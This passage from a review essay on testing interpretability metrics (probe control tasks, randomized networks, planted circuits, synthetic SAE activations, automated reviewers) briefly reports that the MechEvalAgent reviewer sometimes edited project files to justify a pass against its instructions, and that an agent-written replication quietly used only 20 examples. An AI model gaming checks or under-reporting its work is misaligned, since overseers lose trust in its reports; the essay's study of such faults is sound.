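Researchers also have to choose what to randomize. In an experiment on the locations of places, the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them, to separate what the layers add from what the embeddings already contain. Researchers could also shuffle the labels, but this would not have caught the problem with sentiment. A random BERT could pass that test because its activations carry traces of the words.

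The paper calls its test a very low bar. The test can also wrongly fail a method when the correct result is the same for trained and random networks. This was the objection to randomization checks for saliency maps.

### Give the probe a meaningless task

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can memorize, using probes that label each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a recurrent language model.

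The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and uses that label wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always be labeled an adverb. These labels don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
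|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the meaningless one. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way of limiting probes, but it didn't help here. Making the hidden layer much smaller did help, and it barely reduced accuracy.

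Control tasks can also support a finding that comparison with a random network would rule out. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. That comparison alone suggests that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But on the control task, the probe reached about 65% on the second layer and 76% on the untrained network, so individual words were harder to recognize in the second layer. Because the probe still identified parts of speech just as well there, Hewitt and Liang concluded that it must have relied on something the layer had learned.

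This example also reveals a weakness of selectivity, because the same kind of probe got different control scores on different layers. The control score therefore doesn't depend on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found this problem with a probe that prompts the model. The probe got 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested it was the best. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations contain nothing useful for the control task. They do contain the word's identity, which is all the task requires.

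*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. It interprets high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property. Even if that is right, the model may not use the property.

A good control task targets the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would work. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, so position alone can't explain their success. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263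 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Disturb the image and the network

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested metrics for scoring saliency maps. They argue that researchers can't verify that such a metric is valid without knowing the correct maps, but can still check for two kinds of bad behaviour. A metric's scores should hardly change after a minor disturbance, and they should change after a disruptive one.

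Their program, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the image or multiplies the network's weights by random factors. A disturbance is minor if the network's prediction stays the same and disruptive if the prediction changes. The program then recomputes the maps and their scores, and makes four checks:

- Stable scores: after a minor disturbance, the scores have a similar distribution.
- Stable ranking: after a minor disturbance, the metric ranks the saliency methods in the same order.
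- Changed scores: after a disruptive disturbance, the distribution is different.
- Worse scores: after a disruptive disturbance, the maps score lower than before.

Each check gives a number between 0 and 1, and the overall result is their average. These are some of the results for ImageNet photographs, averaged over the two kinds of disturbance:

| Metric | Stable scores | Stable ranking | Changed scores | Worse scores | Overall |
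|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Layer randomization | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Pointing game | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object in the photograph. It is very stable, but it barely reacts when the network stops working properly. Hedström and colleagues suggest this is because the objects are large. If a dog fills 60% of a photograph, a randomly chosen pixel has a 60% chance of lying on it. The pointing game reacted more strongly on a dataset with smaller objects.

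Faithfulness correlation compares saliency with the effect of changing pixels. Even a minor disturbance usually changes how it ranks saliency methods, so a researcher using it to choose a method might pick a different one after an imperceptible change to the images.

No metric came close to 1 overall, partly because of how the first check is scored. Its score is the average p-value from a test of whether the metric's scores changed. When there is no systematic change, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A good metric with a little random noise will therefore get about 0.5 on this check, as three of the four metrics in the table did.

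The layer-randomization check for saliency maps ties for first place in MetaQuantus, although a method that drew random dots would score very well on the check. A metric can therefore score well in MetaQuantus and still have a serious flaw. Hedström and colleagues warn that reliability doesn't imply validity, and they tested only image classifiers.

MetaQuantus can also penalize a valid metric. In a linear model, gradient times input gives each pixel's exact contribution, whatever the weights are. If an experimenter scrambles the weights, the new map is still exact for the scrambled model. A valid measure of faithfulness should give both maps a perfect score, which would make it fail the "worse scores" check.

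### Build a model with a known answer

None of these tests compares a metric with the right answer, which researchers can know only if they build it into the model. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights, so researchers know which component carries out each step. The paper acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

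Compiled models also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and they use only a small part of their activations. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms. They had to train each model's internal steps as well as its answers, because a model trained only to give the right answers could find them in some other way.

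Suppose the program is 3*x* + 2, and one component of the transformer must compute 3*x*. The experimenter runs the model on *x* = 1 but replaces that component's activation with the one from *x* = 4. In the program, the same swap gives 3 × 4 + 2 = 14, so training pushes the transformer's output towards 14. The experimenter also swaps the activations of components outside the circuit. The output should stay at 3 × 1 + 2 = 5, and training penalizes any change. Without this second step, components outside the circuit affected the output. Training usually took between one and eight hours per model on a single graphics processor.

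Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. An earlier comparison, based on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, a faster gradient-based method, did badly, but the benchmark may be unfair to methods that rely on gradients. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained the models until they matched the program perfectly. Still, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

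Even the planted circuits, though correct for one kind of ablation, may be wrong for another. Gupta and colleagues confirmed them by replacing activations with averages, but when they used zeros, components outside the circuit affected the output. Training had only ensured that replacing those components' activations with ones from another input made no difference, so a component could still supply a constant that the rest of the model needed.

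### Synthetic activations

For SAEs, researchers can build just the activations instead of a whole model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) starts with 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, each of which stands for a concept. It creates each activation vector by selecting which concepts are present, giving each a strength, and adding up their directions, each multiplied by its strength. About 34 concepts are present at a time. Some concepts depend on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog", and some tend to occur together.

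This many directions can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, so they overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the amount of overlap by varying the number of dimensions, and this exposed a problem with explained variance, which measures how well an SAE reconstructs the activations. For most SAE designs, more overlap meant worse reconstruction. But Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, reconstructed the activations better as the overlap grew, even though their latents matched the true concepts less well. Researchers couldn't have noticed this on a real language model, where the true concepts aren't known.

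Synthetic data also provides negative controls. Chanin's SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so they were expected to learn only the first 4,096 concepts, which are mostly the common ones. The audit tested TPP on both these concepts and the rest. With 100 latents switched off, TPP's correlation with SAE quality was 0.46 for the first group and 0.75 for the second. A valid score would have correlated more strongly with quality in the first group.

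### Does success on a built model carry over?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. If an SAE fails on data in which every concept really is a direction, it is unlikely to work on a real model. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument about circuits. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the built model is easier in every way that matters. The tiny gradients in InterpBench show how a built model can be harder for a reason unrelated to its size.

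Synthetic results often match real ones, which supports the case that they transfer to real models. In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs found the concepts best despite poor reconstruction, as they had seemed to on real models. Ordinary logistic regression also beat every SAE at detecting concepts, with an average F1 of 0.974 compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. But researchers already knew about both patterns, so it would be stronger evidence if synthetic data led to a new prediction that was later confirmed on a language model.

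The result of a synthetic test can also depend on its settings. Chanin changed how often the synthetic concepts occurred and how much their strengths varied, and the correlation between SCR, another SAEBench score, and SAE quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Some of this spread was noise, because Chanin ran each variation with only one seed. But nobody knows which settings match a real language model, and a researcher who had tried only the most favourable variation would have considered SCR an excellent metric.

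More realistic models make the right answer less certain. Researchers don't know which algorithm a normally trained model has learned, and if they force one on it, they don't know whether a normal model would behave the same way. *Sparse Transformer* tries to avoid this problem with 35 models trained on ordinary text and designed to have interpretable neurons, which serve as the reference for testing other methods. But the evidence that the neurons are interpretable is an automatic explanation score, so using them to validate explanation scores would be circular.

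Planting a single fact in an otherwise normal model is a good compromise. Bastings and colleagues knew only that their models relied on the invented tokens, but that was enough to show that the gradient's L2 norm outperformed its mean on BERT. The norm did poorly on Llama, so the experiment should probably be repeated on each architecture.

### Predict an intervention

A researcher can also test a metric on an ordinary trained model by using it to predict what an intervention will do. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model. The researcher first decides which interventions matter, what form the explanation may take and how to measure errors. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error,

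*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(*q*(model), *e*(*q*)),

where *q*(model) is the actual result of an intervention, *e*(*q*) is the predicted result and *D* measures the difference.

For "Thin plot, superb acting", deleting the four words in turn lowers the toy classifier's score by −0.8, −0.13, 1.2 and −0.13, where a negative number means the score rises. Gradient times input predicts −0.4, 0, 1.2 and 0.4, so its average error is 0.27. Predicting no change for any word gives an average error of 0.57, so gradient times input is informative, although it gets the direction wrong for "acting". Attention weights can't be negative, so reading them as predictions implies that deleting any word lowers the score, which is wrong for three of the four words.

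The test has to use interventions that weren't used to find the circuit. If a search program selects a circuit by ablating components, and a researcher then scores it with the same ablation on the same prompts, a good score may only mean that the search worked. Wang and colleagues ran a better test by using their circuit to predict that GPT-2 would make more mistakes if an extra sentence repeated the name it was supposed to output, and it did.

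If a test uses only a few interventions, many different explanations may predict every result correctly. Using a wide range can take a lot of computation, but may still not single out one explanation, since several circuits can fit the same behaviour.

This test can also reject a correct finding. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads in GPT-2 that normally copy the right name to the output, backup heads kept the behaviour almost intact. Someone who had predicted a collapse might have concluded that the removed heads were unimportant.

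### Matching the test to the fault

The tests catch different faults, and the cheapest ones miss some of the most consequential:

| Fault | Cheapest test that exposes it | Why cheaper tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| TPP is too noisy to compare similar SAEs | New seeds | |
| Untrained transformers get high automatic explanation scores | Random networks | The average score is stable from run to run |
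| The mean of a token's gradient misses planted words | A planted shortcut | It is repeatable and depends on the network's weights |
| Explained variance is high when most latents are wrong | Synthetic activations | It is repeatable and lower for SAEs with random parts |
| Attention weights don't show which words mattered | Predicting the effect of deletions | They are repeatable and depend on the network's weights |

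Attention needed the last kind of test, which researchers could have run with existing models and methods. Deleting each word in turn from 100 film reviews of average length takes about 18,000 runs of the model, a small job for the recurrent classifiers in use at the time.

However, the result would have been evidence only against using attention to measure which words mattered, not against using it to describe where a head attends. Researchers therefore have to state what they think a metric measures before they choose a test, and many of the papers that made these metrics popular never did.

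## Who should run the tests, and when?

The researchers who introduce a metric could test it before it spreads. Reviewers, maintainers of libraries and benchmark suites, and anyone who later tries to replicate the results could also test it. These groups differ in what they know and in what they gain from finding a fault.

### The first paper

The researchers who introduce a metric can test it with the least effort. They know what it is supposed to measure, and their code and models are ready to run, so trying a few new seeds or a network with random weights takes little extra work. But a failed test could ruin the paper. Some researchers take the risk anyway. Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's neurons in the same paper that introduced their activation thresholds, and finding just as many detectors in the rotated layer would have undermined their main claim.

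Registered reports reduce this conflict of interest. A journal reviews the question and the planned method before the authors have any results, and agrees to publish whatever they find if they follow the plan. For a new metric, the plan would name the concept it is meant to measure, the test, and the result that would count as failure. When a metric emerges from open-ended exploration, there is no plan to review at the start, but authors could register a separate validation study once they have a metric worth testing.

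Even careful authors can't test uses that others think of later. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention for translation, years before the dispute over whether attention explains film-review classifiers. So it is reasonable to expect a test from anyone who uses a metric to support a new kind of claim, as well as from its inventor.

### Reviewers who rerun the code

Reviewers have less at stake than authors, but they often lack the time to run the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. They built a system, MechEvalAgent, to do part of a reviewer's work. It reads a project's paper, code and data, reruns the experiments, and fills in a pass-or-fail checklist on whether the claims match the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced,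 and whether they hold in a new setting.

They tested it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks. Ten were repositories people had written for published research. An AI agent had produced the other 20, which were ten replications of known findings and ten answers to open questions. For each project, one of three experts, who had all co-written the paper, filled in the same checklist.

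The experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. In one agent-written replication, for example, the experts noticed nothing wrong, but MechEvalAgent got a correlation of 0.72 where the report gave 0.66. The code had used only the first 20 examples, and the report didn't mention this. The experts also caught problems that MechEvalAgent missed, such as a score reported as an average over the whole task that came from only one part of it.

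| | Human-written | Agent replications | Agent answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist items passed | 78.9% | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| Projects reporting uncertainty or significance | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Agreement between system and expert | 80.5% | 86.4% | 80.5% |
| Expert's time per project | 3.35 hours | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours |

The overall pass rates are similar, but they cover slightly different items because the questions about following instructions apply only to the agents' work. The agents did much worse at reporting uncertainty.

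Over 90% of the 30 projects (at least 28) had at least one reproducibility failure, so at least eight of the ten human-written repositories did. This figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a project failed an item if MechEvalAgent failed it in any of three runs. The reproducibility items also include whether the code repeats itself, and the experts agreed with the system about that only 30% to 40% of the time. But other failures were serious, such as missing code for experiments that a paper reported.

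Rerunning a project's code shows whether it works as described, not whether its metric is valid. A project that ranked words by attention weight could pass every check if its code ran, its results were the same when rerun, and the pattern appeared in a second model. The requirement closest to a validity test is that authors justify their main design choices, and a reviewer might accept a citation as justification.

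Rerunning a project can help when it already includes a control. One agent claimed to have found a circuit for recognizing unanswerable questions, but removing that circuit had only 73% as much effect as removing random components. MechEvalAgent identified the contradiction, while the expert noted only that the justification was insufficient.

Automated reviewers also need testing. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Error-checking tools in other sciences have similar problems. In *Trustworthiness assessment tools must be trustworthy* (2026), Ian Hussey, Lukas Jung and Jamie Cummins discuss the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If ten people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.1, so 3.45 is an error. But if each person answers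 two questions and the researcher averages all 20 answers, 3.45 is possible. At a meeting in September 2026, they asked developers of at least five tools that use GRIM how the tools handled scales with several questions. Most developers were unaware of the issue, and only one had explicitly allowed for it. The other tools may therefore flag correct papers.

### Starting from the claim alone

A more demanding check is to test a paper's claim without its code. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their AI research system the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers but no access to the papers or their repositories, so it had to design and run its own experiments. Three human experts scored the system at 87.2% for use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. It beat Claude Code, a general coding agent, by about 9 to 13 points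 on each.

These scores measure the quality of the attempts, not the share of the 16 claims that held up. But the experts considered some questions that matter for validity, such as whether the system tested causal claims with real interventions, used suitable controls and chose labels that represented the behaviour in question.

A fresh attempt can also show that a metric depends on arbitrary settings, because a new implementation will probably use different prompts, samples and thresholds. If the finding disappears, either it depended on the original settings or the new attempt was poor. A poor attempt is hard to rule out for the safety papers, where Mechanist's average score was only 67.4%.

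### Two checklists

A checklist costs less than a replication. Two from 2026 cover metrics discussed earlier. van der Ben and colleagues want papers that use automatic explanation scores to report:

- the collection of texts
- how many activating examples they used and how they chose them
- the number of independent random draws
- the model that wrote the descriptions
- at least one measure of stability.

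The list doesn't include the model that scores the descriptions, although they cite earlier work in which smaller scoring models gave lower scores.

Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a stability check with two thresholds. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, and the highest-scoring latents in different runs should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. In their experiments, all four scores missed the first threshold when only the random draw changed. The second threshold is lenient, because with about 250 latents, two top-ten lists that share a single latent already overlap more than twice as much as expected by chance. They say that passing both is a minimum condition and doesn't guarantee validity.

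Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose ten items that authors would report when they use methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. These include the exact output being explained, the baseline, how absent features are treated and how the scores were reduced for display. They also include at least one randomization test, one measure of faithfulness, one measure of stability and the known failure modes that apply. In an example about a credit-risk model, the authors would disclose under failure modes that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the method understates their joint effect.

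This checklist comes closer to testing validity, but its tests have weaknesses. A method that draws random dots can pass a randomization test. Authors may also choose among several measures of faithfulness, so they could try several and report the one that most favors their method. One of these measures is the deletion score, which can rank methods differently depending on what replaces the deleted pixels. Requiring a particular measure would prevent selective reporting, but no measure is good enough to require.

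Both checklists are too new to have had much effect, but Bai and colleagues provide weak evidence about the effect of older ones. They note that a top machine learning conference already includes statistical significance in its checklist, yet four of the ten human-written repositories failed that item. The evidence is weak because the sample is small and there is no comparison with work from before the checklist. A better study would count how many papers report several random draws before and after van der Ben and colleagues' proposal, and compare that trend with the trend for a detail not on their list.

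### What library maintainers can do

Library maintainers know exactly what their code computes, which users often don't. But users mostly want methods that are easy to run, so a maintainer who makes them harder to run may lose users to another library.

Software libraries could require users to choose how to reduce a token's gradient to one number, instead of silently using a default. The function could return an error unless the user writes "L2 norm" or "mean". Many people would copy the tutorial's choice, but it would then appear in their code, where a reviewer could see it. Two researchers would also be less likely to report different quantities under the name "saliency".

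Documentation could list the models and tasks on which a metric has passed or failed a test. For the gradient norm, an entry might record that it found planted words reliably in BERT but barely beat random scores at finding subjects in Llama. That is more useful than a general warning to interpret results with care. A message displayed when the code runs would reach more people. The sample code for BertViz, for instance, plots the model's attention weights directly, so someone who copies it can easily miss the caveat on the same page.

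The library that Mechanist uses contains 32 methods, each with instructions that describe common ways the method fails and how to adjust it. Such instructions may work better for AI agents than for people, since an agent can load them every time it runs the method.

A library could also return a random control alongside each result. A user who saw that a probe reached 80% on the trained network and 78% on a random one could be suspicious without knowing the literature. The extra run takes time, so maintainers might let users switch it off, but users would have to choose to do so.

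### Entry to a benchmark suite, and removal from it

A benchmark suite is a good place to require tests, because researchers take a score's inclusion as a reason to optimize it. Chanin's audit of SAEBench used five criteria that would also work as entry requirements. A score should track known quality on synthetic data, rise as an SAE trains, vary little between seeds, separate SAEs by more than its fluctuations, and give the same ranking under interchangeable settings. The first criterion can't be applied to every score, since those based on automatic explanation need real text.

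The test SAEs should be about as similar to each other as the ones researchers will compare. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the scores broadly agreed on the ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For similar SAEs, the correlation was 0.08. An entry test with only very different SAEs would therefore have made the suite look much more consistent than it is in practice.

The tests don't require much computation. According to *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the page for SAE Bench's software package, evaluating one SAE of moderate size takes about 115 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, after 177 minutes of setup. Adding an SAE with random weights to a comparison would take about two more hours. Five independent runs, with the setup repeated each time, would take about a day.

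Maintainers have less reason to remove a score than to add one. The suite's developers added the more reliable version of sparse probing after publication and kept the old one, so the page now lists nine evaluations but gives the total as eight. Removing a score can also undermine published conclusions. For example, dropping SCR and TPP, as Chanin recommends, would weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs.

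Version 0.6.0 of the package, from early May 2026, lists SCR and TPP without a warning. That release predates the audit, so it doesn't show how the maintainers responded. They have used warning labels before, marking the RAVEL evaluation as "under development" in an older release of SAE Bench. They also keep a frozen version of the code that reproduces the original paper's results, so users could still compute the old numbers if the maintainers removed SCR and TPP from the current version.

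### Later replication

Outsiders have no stake in a metric's reputation, but they have to learn how it works and may get little credit for checking it. Chanin had an unusual advantage as a co-author of SAEBench. The two papers suggest that careful audits can get recognition. SAEBench appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, and the conference's 2026 site lists Chanin's audit. A paper confirming that a popular metric works would probably attract less interest, so replication venues might help most with such results.

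Some checks are published outside conferences. Chanin left out SAEBench's absorption score, which detects latents that fail to respond because more specific latents have taken over. In the newsletter post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak compared that score with a control that used random directions. When the feature was whether a word is capitalized, the score was 0.12, compared with 0.03 for the control. An older version of the metric, which checks what the model uses, found no absorption in 727 tokens on Gemma 2 2B or 273 on Gemma 2 9B.

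The difference is small and depends on one property, as the author acknowledges. It may mean that the newer score detects a pattern that has no effect on the model's output. The author published the code, so the suite's maintainers could repeat the comparison on other properties before deciding whether to change the score.

### Does early testing slow down research?

Requiring tests causes delay and risks enforcing the wrong test. If libraries had removed every saliency method that failed the original randomization check in 2018, they would have dropped guided backpropagation. Three years later, Yona and Greenfeld showed that it passes when the correct maps for the trained and random networks differ. A mistaken rule is harder to correct than a mistaken paper, because once a rule excludes a method, fewer people keep using it and discover that it works.

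Labeling how a metric is used avoids much of this problem. A researcher could use any metric to decide what to look at next and describe that use as exploratory, but a metric that supports a conclusion would need evidence that it is valid for that kind of conclusion. Library maintainers could make the same distinction by putting an untested score in an experimental module and keeping it out of the defaults and introductory tutorials.

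Exploratory use can still cause harm. If a researcher uses a score that changes with the random draw to pick ten latents for further study, later interventions may expose false claims about those ten but won't reveal better candidates the score missed. Labels also get lost when a picture from an exploratory notebook ends up in a paper.

Reviewers can check the label by asking whether the paper's conclusion would still hold if the metric were worthless. It would if researchers used a heatmap only to find a faulty line in a prompt and then tested a correction, but not if they recommended a new SAE design because of its higher SCR score.
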